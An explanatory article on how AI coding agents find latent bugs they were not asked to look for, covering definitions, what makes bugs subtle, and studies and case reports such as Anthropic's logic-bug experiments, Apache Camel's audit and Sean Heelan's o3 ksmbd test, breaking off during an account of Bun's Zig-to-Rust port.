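# How AI coding models find subtle bugs that nobody asked them to look for

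## What counts as a bug nobody asked for

A coding model has to read existing code to add a feature, check a proposed change or translate a program into another programming language. That code usually contains bugs nobody has found, and the model sometimes reports one even though the user asked for something else.

Suppose a developer at a clinic asks a model to add an option to export the appointment list as a spreadsheet. The file the model opens already contains older code that exports the same list as plain text. That code writes appointments in batches of one hundred and skips the last batch unless it is full, so a clinic with 250 appointments gets an exported list of 200 and no error message. The model adds the spreadsheet option and, at the end of its reply, tells the developer that the text export can lose up to 99 appointments.

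The fault in the text export is a latent bug, a defect already in the code that nobody has noticed or that has caused no failure anyone recognised. It breaks an invariant, a rule that the program must always satisfy and that programmers often don't write down. The invariant here is that every stored appointment appears in the exported file. The model's remark is an unrequested finding, a report of a latent bug from a model that was given a task other than finding it.

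The model in this example works as a coding agent, a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps. OpenAI sells one called Codex, and its *Codex manual* lists writing, reviewing and debugging code, and explaining unfamiliar code, among the agent's uses. An agent may come across existing bugs during any of these tasks. A program called a harness supplies the model's instructions, files and tools, so the developer's typed request is only part of what the model receives. According to OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, the Codex harness collects instruction files named AGENTS.md from the project's folders and inserts them into the conversation before the user's request.

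Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes to the code base that someone reviews before they are added. They call the code just before the changes the base and the code just after them the head. The maintainers, who are responsible for the project, decide which changes to accept and which bugs get fixed.

Researchers measure success at bug finding in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose the clinic's maintainers have a list of 20 known bugs in their program and ask an agent to search for bugs without showing it the list. The agent submits 10 reports, 4 of which match bugs on the list. Its recall, the share of the known bugs that it reported, is 4 out of 20, or 20%. Its precision, the share of its reports that match listed bugs, is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The maintainers then check the other 6 reports and conclude that 5 describe real defects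 missing from their list. The agent's validity, the share of its reports that judges consider real defects, is therefore 9 out of 10, or 90%.

Precision therefore depends heavily on who drew up the list. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used the bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the following eighteen months. Under this definition, a correct report of a bug that nobody fixed in that period lowers precision. *PROBE* measured validity with a separate panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each reported bug on a realistic user input, and left inconclusive verdicts out of the calculation.

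### How much the user asked for

A bug that a model finds in a deliberate audit, where someone tells it to search code for bugs, is not an unrequested finding, however surprising the bug. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a list of files, chosen to include at least one bug already on record, and told them to find and fix the high-impact bugs there and to keep scanning after the first one. They call the task proactive because the agent gets no written report of the bug, whereas in reactive fixing a person has already described what goes wrong. But the agents still knew that they should look for bugs. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, make the same point about a line of earlier tests, in which "the agent knows it is looking for bugs".

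Some bugs found in code review are partly unrequested, because the developer asked for bugs in the pull request and the reviewer found them in other code. A reviewer can hardly judge a change without reading the code around it, some of which is old and faulty. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its reviewing product, describes several agents that examine the change together with the surrounding code. The product labels findings "Important", "Nit" (a minor issue) or "Pre-existing" (a bug that was there before the pull request). Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a pre-existing bug in TrueNAS, an open-source project, in code next to the change under review.

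The person who receives unrequested bug reports may not be pleased. A writer for LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, examined Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews patches (proposed changes) sent to a mailing list. The writer worried that the tool would send old problems to an author who had only touched nearby code, and then to the next author if nobody fixed them. The writer tried to count such cases by searching the reviews for phrases like "pre-existing". A reader objected that this misses any old bug the tool reports without identifying it as old. The objection is fair, and it applies to any count that relies on a tool's own labels.

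In a third setting, the user describes one bug and the agent finds another while tracing it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and is used in their training, includes this situation as an example. According to the document, a user who asks for one repair probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. These findings are also only partly unrequested, because the user did not mention the other bug but the request already had the agent looking for a fault in the code.

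Some requests have nothing to do with finding bugs, such as adding a spreadsheet option or porting a program to another programming language or system. A latent bug reported during this work is fully unrequested.

In most borderline cases, a bug counts as one nobody asked for if the agent could have properly done everything the user asked without mentioning it. The bug in the clinic's text export counts because the spreadsheet option works whether or not anyone fixes the text export.

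If the clinic's AGENTS.md file contains the line "mention anything odd", a resulting finding is partly requested, even though nobody asked the agent to go looking. The developer may have forgotten the line, or a colleague may have written it, but somebody still asked for such reports, and the harness passed that request to a model that OpenAI has trained to follow such files closely. Permission seems different from a request. Zed's *Leaked Prompts*, which the makers of the Zed code editor publish openly, includes an instruction not to fix unrelated bugs, "but you may mention them in your final message". An agent that mentions one is still doing something nobody requested. A finding that comes from a trained disposition is also unrequested. If the passage in Claude's constitution counted as a request, no Claude model could ever make an unrequested finding, and the term would be useless. Whether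 a finding is requested depends on what people gave the model for that run, including the harness's instructions as well as the user's message.

A bug that blocks the task is also hard to classify. If the new spreadsheet option must call an old function to fetch its data and that function crashes, the agent's report of the crash is, strictly by the definition, an unrequested finding, because the developer asked for an export option. But the agent cannot do the job without dealing with the crash, and OpenAI instructs Codex to end a run with either an edit or an explicit statement of what blocks it. The report is therefore part of the work, and the case belongs with the partly unrequested ones. It is also weak evidence of attentiveness, because a crash is hard to miss. If the old function silently dropped appointments instead, the new spreadsheet would be missing them too. Reporting the fault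 would still fall within the task, since the developer presumably wanted a complete spreadsheet, but the agent would have to spot it without an error message.

### Bugs and other complaints about code

A vulnerability is a fault that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent, such as reading another patient's appointments. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. The lost appointments at the clinic, for example, harm the staff and patients but give an attacker no opening. The two categories overlap, and Li and colleagues list a missing permission check as one ordinary bug type among many. The distinction matters for evidence because, as Paina and colleagues note, earlier work on bug finding often concentrated on security vulnerabilities, frequently on ones that someone can reliably exploit. A researcher can confirm that kind of bug by testing whether the exploit works, but has to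 know what the clinic's text file should contain to see that it is wrong.

Style complaints are easier to set aside because fixing them doesn't change how the program behaves. They concern confusing names, untidy formatting or code that is hard to follow. Li and colleagues told their agents to ignore them, and when collecting bugs for their test they also excluded documentation changes and refactoring, which is reorganising code without changing what it does. By default, Anthropic's reviewer looks for errors in behaviour and ignores formatting preferences and missing tests, although a project can ask for more in its instruction files.

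People disagree about whether a missing feature counts as a bug. If the clinic has always worked in one time zone and its program handles only one, support for a second is a feature nobody built. Paina and colleagues apply a rule of this sort and don't count a problem as a bug if the program did not yet support the input that triggers it. Li and colleagues, however, list as bugs a missing rule in a parser (the part of a program that interprets its input) and a missing entry in a table of permitted values, though a maintainer could describe either as an unbuilt feature. The best available test is whether the program is presented as handling the case, and the evidence for that may be in its documentation, a function's name or the assumptions built into the neighbouring code.

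### Old code and code the model has just written

An agent can also make mistakes of its own, and whether it catches them is a separate question. Patel and colleagues study this using pairs of pull requests from open-source projects, where the later request repairs a defect that the earlier one introduced. They give the agent the earlier task and use hidden tests to check whether its version avoids the defect. They reasonably call such defects latent too, but these are faults that the agent may be about to create. A user who asks for an export option is implicitly asking for one that works, so a mistake in the new code falls within the request.

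A mistake in new work can later count as a latent bug. In an example from Patel and colleagues, a contributor changed how Pytest, a program for testing Python code, recognises virtual environments, which are self-contained Python installations. The change passed review, but the new code looked for a marker file that environments made with conda, a widely used package manager, did not have. As a result, Pytest was collecting test files from installed packages, a problem that surfaced twenty-three days later. The fault began as the contributor's own slip, but for an agent that opened the file two weeks after the change to add something else, it would have been a latent bug in human-written code.

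A reproducing test fails on the present code because of the reported bug and passes once somebody fixes it. Such a test can help show when the bug was introduced. At the clinic, the test would store 250 appointments, run the text export and count the entries in the file. If it fails on the code from before the agent began, the bug was already there. Patel and colleagues use the same idea when they require the test for the later repair to fail on the code as the earlier pull request left it.

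It is harder to date a bug when new code exposes a weakness in old code. Suppose an old function fails on an empty list, but no part of the program passed it one until the agent added a new feature. Under the rule Paina and colleagues use, the old function had no bug if the program did not support empty lists at the time. In that case the agent's change introduced the bug, even though the line that fails is years old.

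### Reading, noticing, mentioning and being right

Every unrequested finding has to pass four steps, and a failure at any of them leaves the user without a correct report.

The model must first read the faulty code, and the harness affects how much of a project enters its input. Zed instructs its agent to read only the relevant portions of large files when it can. OpenAI's recommended instructions have Codex decide which files it will need and read them in batches. At the clinic, an agent that searched for the menu of export options and opened only those lines would never have seen the code for the text export.

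Next, the model must notice the fault. Here, "notice" means that the model identifies the problem in the text it produces while working, whether in its reasoning or in a note between steps. The word does not imply awareness. A log of the run can prove that the agent opened a file, but it is less reliable evidence of noticing, because a model may pick up on something that it never writes down.

The next step is mentioning the fault in a message that the user sees. An agent can notice a fault without mentioning it. CtxGap, a measure from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), compares how well the same questions can be answered from the agent's reports and from the full record of its work. The record of one run on Django, a toolkit for building websites, shows that the agent had identified a risk that, after a password change, some users could get a server error on another device instead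 of being logged out. A supervisor who reads only the reports would learn of such a risk only if the agent mentioned it. In a deliberate audit, the instruction to report bugs largely takes care of this step, so an agent's success there doesn't show that it would mention a bug unasked.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of reading the code that contains a latent bug, a 40% chance of noticing the bug if it reads the code, a 50% chance of mentioning the bug if it notices, and a 90% chance of describing the bug correctly if it mentions it. With these invented figures, the chance of a correct unrequested finding is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 9%. A user who hears nothing cannot tell which step failed, and each failure needs a different remedy. For example, an instruction to mention bugs does not help if the agent never opened the file.

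The last requirement is that the report be correct. Some products check this before anyone sees a report. Anthropic's reviewing agents, for instance, verify suspected bugs and filter out false alarms before they post. A report can be wrong because it misreads the code, blames the wrong cause for a real symptom, or describes the code accurately but misunderstands what people wanted it to do. For example, if the clinic sends its text file to an old system that accepts only full batches of one hundred, and a second program delivers the remainder, the skipped batch is deliberate and the clinic has lost nothing.

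## What makes a bug subtle

The clinic's text export can lose appointments for years before anyone finds out, even though the fault occurs almost every time someone uses it. The bug stays hidden because the program doesn't crash, nobody wrote down the invariant, and a loop that writes full batches looks like sensible code. Other bugs are hard to find for different reasons. This section separates five properties that make bugs hard to find, because a method that exposes a bug with one of them may be useless against a bug with another.

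### Five properties that hide a bug

Some bugs give no sign that anything went wrong. The maintainers of Apache Camel, an open-source framework that moves data between systems, found one in their code for an Amazon message queue. Each message in this kind of queue carries an identifier that lets the queue discard duplicates. Camel gave every message in a batch the same identifier, so the queue kept the first and discarded the rest as duplicates, without an error or warning.

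Other bugs appear only in rare circumstances. For Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers had Claude write mathematical proofs that the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries had certain security properties. The work exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, one of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. A bug can also depend on timing. One Camel component shared data between threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, and corrupted the data only when two conversions overlapped.

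The cause of a bug may be in a different file from its effect, or from the place where a programmer last tried to fix it. VentureBeat describes a bug of this kind in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs, had found nothing. Claude read the project's change history, inferred that an earlier fix was incomplete, and followed the same logic into another file, where the problem remained. Someone who read only the repaired file would have had little reason to suspect this.

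A bug is harder to spot when it breaks a rule that nobody wrote down, because a reader has nothing to compare the code with. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to examine the settings of 25 open-source projects and found 162 combinations that the programs accepted although their documentation didn't explain what should happen. In one case, a setting required clients to prove their identity with certificates. A second setting, meant only to delay that check, switched it off entirely, and nobody noticed for 21 years. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) traces bugs in the code that comes with the Rust language to its programmers' unstated assumptions that other code wouldn't stop abruptly, that users' own functions would behave correctly, and that the underlying system would do what they expected.

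Writing a rule down takes work. For a blockchain program, Category Labs wrote the rule that any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay at least its fees when it runs. Proving that a model of the system satisfied this one rule took four person-weeks in 2025. Even when a rule is written down, people may not check it. According to Camel's documentation, an option called forceWrites made sure data reached the disk, but the option had done nothing since version 2.20.

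Finally, faulty code can look normal. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* describes an experiment in which five models wrote code for ten common production problems and then reviewed their own work, over 3,000 trials. One task was a function that repeats a failed request after waits of one, two and four seconds. The code was tidy and the models approved it. But clients using it would all wait for the same intervals and could then hit a recovering server at the same time. The models caught the critical failures 13% of the time in general reviews and every time when asked what could break in production. These models were checking code they had just written, and a question about 1,000 simultaneous clients reveals much of the answer. Still, the models evidently had the knowledge to explain faults they missed in general reviews.

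### What tests, fuzzing and reviewers miss

An automated test runs a program on an input that a programmer chose and checks whether the result is what the programmer expected. It can catch a silent bug only if somebody thought of the case. The programmer who forgot about a partly filled last batch when writing the clinic's export might well forget it again when writing the test, or might test with exactly one hundred appointments because the number is convenient.

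Fuzzing removes the need to think of each case, but a fuzzer still needs an oracle, a way of telling that a result is wrong. Fuzzers commonly rely on crashes, because a crash is a fault in almost any program. A program that wrote 200 appointments to a text file instead of 250 would pass if it didn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as cases where software conflicts with the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

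Fuzzing can miss crashes too, if the input that causes them is rare enough. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, in projects that fuzzers had already tested for years, using millions of hours of processor time.

A fuzzer can search for bugs that don't crash the program if it has a rule to check. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system that adds such rules, called invariants, to the program as explicit checks. The fuzzer then favours inputs that bring the program closer to breaking one. On two benchmarks, the system found between 34% and 370% more bugs than leading agent systems. Property-based testing, which Anthropic considers suitable for many kinds of logic bug, also checks many inputs against a stated property. Both techniques require a person or model to work out the right property first.

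Human reviewers can recognize a bug without seeing a crash, even when the rule it breaks isn't written down. They know from general knowledge, for example, that an export should contain every appointment. But they have limited time and tend to concentrate on the lines that changed, so they are weak at finding bugs that span several files. They also have to imagine the conditions under which the code will run. Camel's maintainers think that someone reading code from top to bottom will almost never spot a bug that depends on the timing of two threads.

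### A file that ends at two gigabytes

Before releasing version 4.22, Camel's maintainers told an AI model to search their 19-year-old code for bugs. They credit the audit with finding 165 bugs, all of which they fixed. One bug affected files larger than 2 GB on Linux.

Camel copied such files with transferTo, a Java method that moves bytes from an open file to another destination. The method returns the number of bytes it moved, which can be smaller than the number requested. On Linux, a single call moves at most about 2 GB. Suppose a hospital sends a 5 GB scan through Camel. Camel calls transferTo once, which copies roughly the first 2 GB, but Camel doesn't check the returned number and continues as though the copy were complete. The recipient gets a file with the right name and less than half of its contents. Correct code would check the number and keep calling the method until the whole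 file was copied.

Nothing crashes here because transferTo is allowed to copy only part of a file. The rule that a copy must be as long as the original is so obvious that hardly anyone would write it down. A test that compared the two lengths would reveal the bug, but only with a file of more than 2 GB, and programmers prefer small test files because they are quick. A fuzzer that generates small inputs would never reach the limit. Human reviewers would see one line that copies one file, and to find the bug they would have to remember that the method can stop early and notice that no code handles that case.

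### A buffer that was once large enough

The second example, a vulnerability in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), also came from a deliberate audit. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran Claude on one kernel source file after another and asked it each time to find a vulnerability.

The fault is in the server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. A client that wants to lock a file gives the server an owner ID of up to 1,024 bytes. If a second client then asks for the same lock, the server refuses, and its reply includes the first client's owner ID. The other fields take up 32 bytes, so the reply can reach 1,056 bytes. The server writes it into a buffer, a reserved area of memory, that holds only 112 bytes. If the owner ID is longer than 80 bytes, the server writes past the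 end of the buffer and overwrites whatever the kernel keeps there.

The programmer who set the buffer to 112 bytes chose that size deliberately. The buffer stores recent replies so that the server can send them again. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reproduces the programmer's note on the original change, from September 2003, which explains that 112 bytes would hold the largest reply among the operations then covered and says that locking would follow soon. The size was apparently right at the time and became wrong when somebody added lock replies without enlarging the buffer. Under the rule that Paina and colleagues use, the bug would date from that later addition.

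In this case someone had written the invariant down, but in a note from before Linux developers adopted Git. A reviewer of the locking code would have had to work out how large a refusal could become and compare that with a limit set earlier for other operations. Ordinary tests would pass because such long owner IDs are legal but unusual. Random input would rarely include a long ID and also take two clients through the right sequence of requests.

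### Twenty-one logic bugs, with and without the rule

Anthropic's study of logic bugs comes closer than either example to showing which property makes a bug hardest for a model to find. Its researchers ran the same searches with and without telling the model which invariant the code broke (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*).

The researchers collected 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database program SQLite, eight from the PNG image library image-png, and four from compression programs (three from zstd and one from Brotli). Maintainers had since fixed all of them, so the researchers had a faulty and a repaired version of each program. They gave the model the faulty source code but not the repair, and counted a bug as rediscovered if the model submitted an input on which the two versions behaved differently.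 The model had three runs per bug with each method, could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and needed to succeed only once.

In the blind trials the model received only the code, and in the informed trials it also received the violated invariant. The researchers compared four methods, all with Claude Mythos 5:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code and looks for faults.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the program is correct, and a step that fails points to a possible bug.
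- In assisted fuzzing, the model works with a fuzzer.
- In symbolic execution, an analysis engine runs the program with unknowns in place of actual values and calculates which values would lead to a particular result.

| Method | Bugs rediscovered blind | Bugs rediscovered with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
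| Assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 found by the model's reading, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

Knowing the rule made a large difference to the two methods that rely on reading, but very little to fuzzing. This fits poorly with the gains that *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* attributes to fuzzing with stated invariants. However, that paper's benchmarks came from a security competition and a vulnerability database, while Anthropic chose logic bugs.

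The researchers also gave nine models the blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, four more than Mythos 5. Newer models might have read about the bugs during training, so the researchers asked each model about all 21 without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 appeared to recall three, but it claimed to recall made-up bugs about as often. Opus 5 and later models each recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards.

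The fairest comparison uses the nine bugs that no model recognised. Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered none of them, Opus 4.5 one and Mythos 5.2 five. By subtraction, Mythos 5.2 found ten of the other twelve. Memory may explain part of its higher rate on those twelve, but Opus 4.5, which recognised none of the bugs, also did better on them, finding four, so they were probably easier to begin with. The improvement from one bug to five among the unrecognised nine suggests that newer models are better at the task itself, although nine bugs is a very small sample, and a model that can't recall a bug when asked may still benefit from having read about it.

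The researchers took an input that triggers a difference as evidence that the model had understood the violated rule, which they acknowledge is an assumption. A model that submits hundreds of odd inputs could trigger a difference by luck. Blind fuzzing scored zero, which suggests that luck rarely suffices, but a model that has read the code could still make a lucky guess. The score can also miss real understanding when a model explains the fault correctly but fails to construct an input that triggers it.

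During the same runs, the models found 316 distinct bugs outside the chosen set, all in the old versions of the projects. These don't count as unrequested because they came from a deliberate audit. A language model acting as judge verified the findings and removed duplicates. Anthropic found that 189 of the bugs had already been fixed or were known to the maintainers, so about 60% have some confirmation from outside the experiment. It was reporting the other 127, which the maintainers had yet to confirm or reject, so the only evidence for those was the judge's verdict.

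In a separate search of current software, code review found a flaw in the firmware updates of Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, and another in macOS that could give a local user full control of the computer. Informal proofs revealed several dozen problems in the Rust compiler and more than 100 in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs can safely run inside the kernel. The researchers concluded, according to Help Net Security, that recent models are "capable of identifying logic bugs without human guidance or specialized tooling".

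### Working out what the code should do

The jump from 11 bugs to 20, or from 8 to 21, suggests that much of the difficulty lies in inferring what the code was meant to do. The researchers similarly name "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge. Once Mythos 5 knew the rule, it could nearly always find the violation and build an input to demonstrate it, even though these bugs had been subtle enough to reach released software.

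Engineers at WorkOS, a software company, had a similar experience with a single security flaw. Models missed it when asked generally to find security problems in the affected code. The engineers then rewrote their instructions to spell out each reasoning step the models had missed, until the models found the flaw fairly reliably. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the programmer's blog "I've done some things", describes a test with nine bugs that several models could identify if someone pointed them at the fault and told them what to look for. The author chose the bugs partly for that reason, so the test can't show how common such bugs are. SRLabs, a security firm, also says that AI review tools still struggle to infer a system's invariants.

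But the informed trials did more than explain the code's purpose. A database program has many rules, so telling the model which one matters also tells it which parts of the program to examine. The 316 side findings support this concern, because a blind run that found a different real bug earned no credit. The model may therefore have missed some of the ten bugs in blind code review because it searched elsewhere, not because it could not infer the rule. A fairer test would point the model to the right function without revealing the rule, and measure how much of the gap remained.

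A bug can also survive when everybody knows the rule. Rust guarantees that programs written in its safe subset never read memory they have already released. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that does. It takes a reference to an item in a nested array and, while still calculating the item's position, releases the array containing that item. The compiler doesn't detect that these two actions conflict, so it accepts the program. Developers traced the fault to a compiler version from April 2019. The rule was well known, but few people would write such an expression, so the rare trigger probably did more to hide this bug than any uncertainty about what the compiler should do.

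The small sample weakens the finer comparisons more than the main result. If the 21 bugs were a random sample, 11 successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 32% and 72%. Code review's three-bug lead over informal proofs in the blind trials could easily be chance. A gain of nine or thirteen bugs on the same set of 21 is much harder to attribute to chance.

The choice of projects is a more serious limit. SQLite and image-png supplied 17 of the 21 bugs, and all four projects take an input and return an output that researchers can compare between versions. That comparison is poorly suited to bugs that depend on timing or on messages between two computers. The projects also work with widely documented languages and file formats, so a model can learn from public documents what a PNG decoder should produce. Public documents don't cover requirements specific to one organization,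 such as how a particular clinic wants its appointments exported.

Camel's maintainers offer a similar explanation for their results. They think the model could infer how one component should behave from neighbouring ones, because the components follow the same conventions and the model's training data probably included much of Camel's public history, documentation and discussion. They didn't test this explanation. They also report that the model was sometimes wrong, for instance when it reported a timing fault without seeing the lock that prevented it.

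A model has less to go on in a private program with few conventions, but the task can supply part of what is missing. For example, an agent adding a spreadsheet export to the clinic's program has to decide what its code will do with a last batch of fifty appointments. Once it decides to include them, it can check whether the old text export does the same.

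## Recorded cases of unrequested findings

Deliberate audits account for many of the best-known bugs that models have found, including the one in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* and the 316 extra bugs in Anthropic's study of logic bugs. The other settings have produced fewer well-documented cases. In each of these cases, the exact request matters as much as the bug, because it determines how far the model went beyond what it was asked to do.

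### Old bugs in code review

Each agent in Anthropic's Code Review looks for a different kind of problem in a pull request. The system then checks the suspected bugs against what the code actually does, removes duplicates, ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts each one as a comment on the relevant line. According to Anthropic, an average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

Code Review's "Pre-existing" label records a bug's age but not its severity, so an old bug that destroys data gets the same label as one that puts the wrong colour on a help page. Because Code Review counts old bugs separately, a project can block any change with an Important finding without requiring developers to fix bugs their changes didn't introduce.

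Anthropic's example of an old bug comes from TrueNAS, whose software runs storage servers. A developer was reorganising code that handles encrypted storage. According to Anthropic, Code Review found that a type mismatch in neighbouring code was emptying the cache of encryption keys on every sync without any error. A type mismatch occurs when code treats one kind of data as another. Anthropic doesn't describe this one further, but a program could lose keys this way if it stored a disk's number as the numeral 5 and later looked for the text "5". The two would never match, so the program would treat the disk as missing and delete its key.

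The finding was partly unrequested, because the developer wanted a review of the reorganised code and the bug was outside it. But the product has its agents examine the surrounding code and gives them a label for old bugs they find there, so the finding was less spontaneous than it sounds. The case also relies on Anthropic's own account, which doesn't include an assessment from TrueNAS's maintainers or say whether they fixed the bug.

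Anthropic has used Code Review on its own pull requests for months. According to Anthropic, the tool reports findings on 84% of pull requests that change more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per pull request, and on 31% of those under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these bugs were already in the code before the pull request. It also says its engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. It doesn't explain how it counted, but the figure may come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every comment, since Anthropic collects those clicks after the pull request merges.

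A low count of findings marked false is weak evidence of accuracy, regardless of how the engineers marked them, because people often ignore a false alarm without marking it. Suppose Code Review posts 1,000 findings, 80 of them are false, and engineers mark one false finding in ten. They would mark 8 findings, or 0.8%, although the true error rate is 8%. An independent checker would test a random sample of findings, whether or not the engineer who wrote the change had reacted to them. The engineers in this case also work for the company that sells the product. The figure covers all findings together, so it doesn't give a separate error rate for findings about old bugs, which an engineer busy with a new change may be especially likely to skip.

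*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) counts how often Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews Linux kernel patches, reports old bugs. Exelbierd took 204 reviews from the mailing list for the kernel's memory management and sorted their 466 findings with a script that searched for telltale phrases. About 9% of the findings were explicitly about problems older than the patch, and another 12% were about how the patch interacted with existing code. The older problems appeared in 19% of the reviews, where they took up an average of 28% of the review.

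The true share is probably higher, because such a count misses old bugs that Sashiko doesn't identify as old. An LWN reader, pm215 (2026), raised this objection in *does this undercount "complains about existing problem" ?* and pointed to a review that dealt only with old problems and had probably gone uncounted. Exelbierd accepted the example and explained that he had chosen not to use a language model to judge the findings.

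He also didn't check whether the findings were correct. Andrew Morton, a senior kernel maintainer, has cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer, replied that the figure is for whole reviews, so individual comments must be wrong more often. Neither gave a separate figure for old bugs. As with Anthropic's product, these findings are only partly unrequested, since Sashiko's instructions to the model include reading the code around the patch.

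Exelbierd also tested whether Sashiko reports the same old bug each time somebody changes nearby code. He looked at 16 parts of the kernel with at least five reviewed patches each and found only one pair of similar findings, which came from one author's similar patches. He concluded that repetition isn't what annoys the maintainers. Another possible explanation for the result is that Sashiko reports an old bug in one review and misses it in the next. Exelbierd's data can't establish whether this happened, because maintainers may have fixed the bugs quickly, few patches may have changed the same code, and a comparison of wording can miss two different descriptions of the same bug.

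### A test that turned up a second bug

Running a model repeatedly on the same code makes it easier to see how erratic the model is. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, did this in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025) with o3, a model OpenAI released that year. He had found a vulnerability by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over the SMB protocol, and wanted to know whether o3 could find it too. The vulnerability was a use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it. By then the memory may hold something else, possibly data from an attacker.

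Heelan first gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing everything relevant to the bug, and ran the test 100 times. The model found the bug in 8 runs. In 66 runs it concluded there was no bug, and Heelan counted 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, presumably because the last one counts reports and a run can produce more than one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

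Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, which covered all the commands a client can send, and ran it another 100 times. The model found the known bug only once. But in the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar bug he hadn't known about.

The new bug was in the code that logs a user off. SMB lets a client attach two connections to one session, and both share a single record of who the user is. When a logoff request arrives on the first connection, the server waits for other requests on that connection to finish, then frees the record without waiting for requests on the second connection. If one of those is still running, it may try to read the record after the server has freed it. Each piece of code looks reasonable by itself, so a reader has to imagine two requests running at the same time to find the bug.

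Kernel developers fixed the bug, and its entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, *CVE-2025-37899*, links to several changes in the stable versions of the kernel. This finding is much better confirmed than the one in the TrueNAS case.

The logoff bug surprised Heelan, but it was the kind he had asked o3 to find, since his prompt told the model to look for use-after-free bugs in the code. He had a different bug in mind and left the model to find it. The runs were therefore deliberate audits, even though people could easily describe the result as a bug that turned up during a search for another. The finding would have been partly unrequested if Heelan had described the known bug to o3, asked for a repair, and also received a warning about the logoff code.

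A smaller discovery from the same experiment comes closer to an unrequested finding. Heelan had proposed to fix the known bug by making the server forget the record's location immediately after freeing it. When he read about the logoff bug, he realised that a second connection could still use the record in the brief interval between those two steps. He had asked o3 to find bugs, but when he went back to its reports on the known bug, he saw that some also correctly explained this problem with the obvious fix, while others contained the same mistake he had made.

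Heelan admits he might not have read every report carefully enough to benefit from that objection. In the larger test, he estimated the ratio of useful to useless output at about 1 to 50. Users may miss a real problem that a model mentions if it appears among many false reports.

Some impressive findings come from direct requests to debug, so they don't count as unrequested. Filippo Valsorda had written code for a fairly new cryptographic algorithm, but the code rejected every valid signature. After half an hour of debugging, he gave up for the day and let Claude Code try, expecting little. It quickly diagnosed a complex low-level bug. Valsorda had asked about that specific failure, a test was already failing because of it, and the faulty code was his own new work.

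### Old bugs in a program under translation

Translation should give an agent a good chance to find bugs it wasn't asked to look for, because it must read every line and work out what the code does. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one very large translation. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig code had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and Sumner merged the result after eleven days. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

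The agents' instructions gave them little scope to fix or report old bugs. *Bun (the js runtime) is being vibe-ported from zig to rust* (2026) reproduces the opening of their guide, which told them to capture the logic of each Zig file faithfully and keep the same control flow. They were to leave a note rather than guess when they weren't confident of a translation. The opening rules also provide for notes about speed and about code that had to be rearranged for Rust, but not about suspected bugs in the original. In the trial run that set the pattern, one agent translated each file and two others checked that the Rust code behaved like the Zig code. If the first agent had corrected an old bug without saying so, the other two would have had reason to reject the correction as a translation error.

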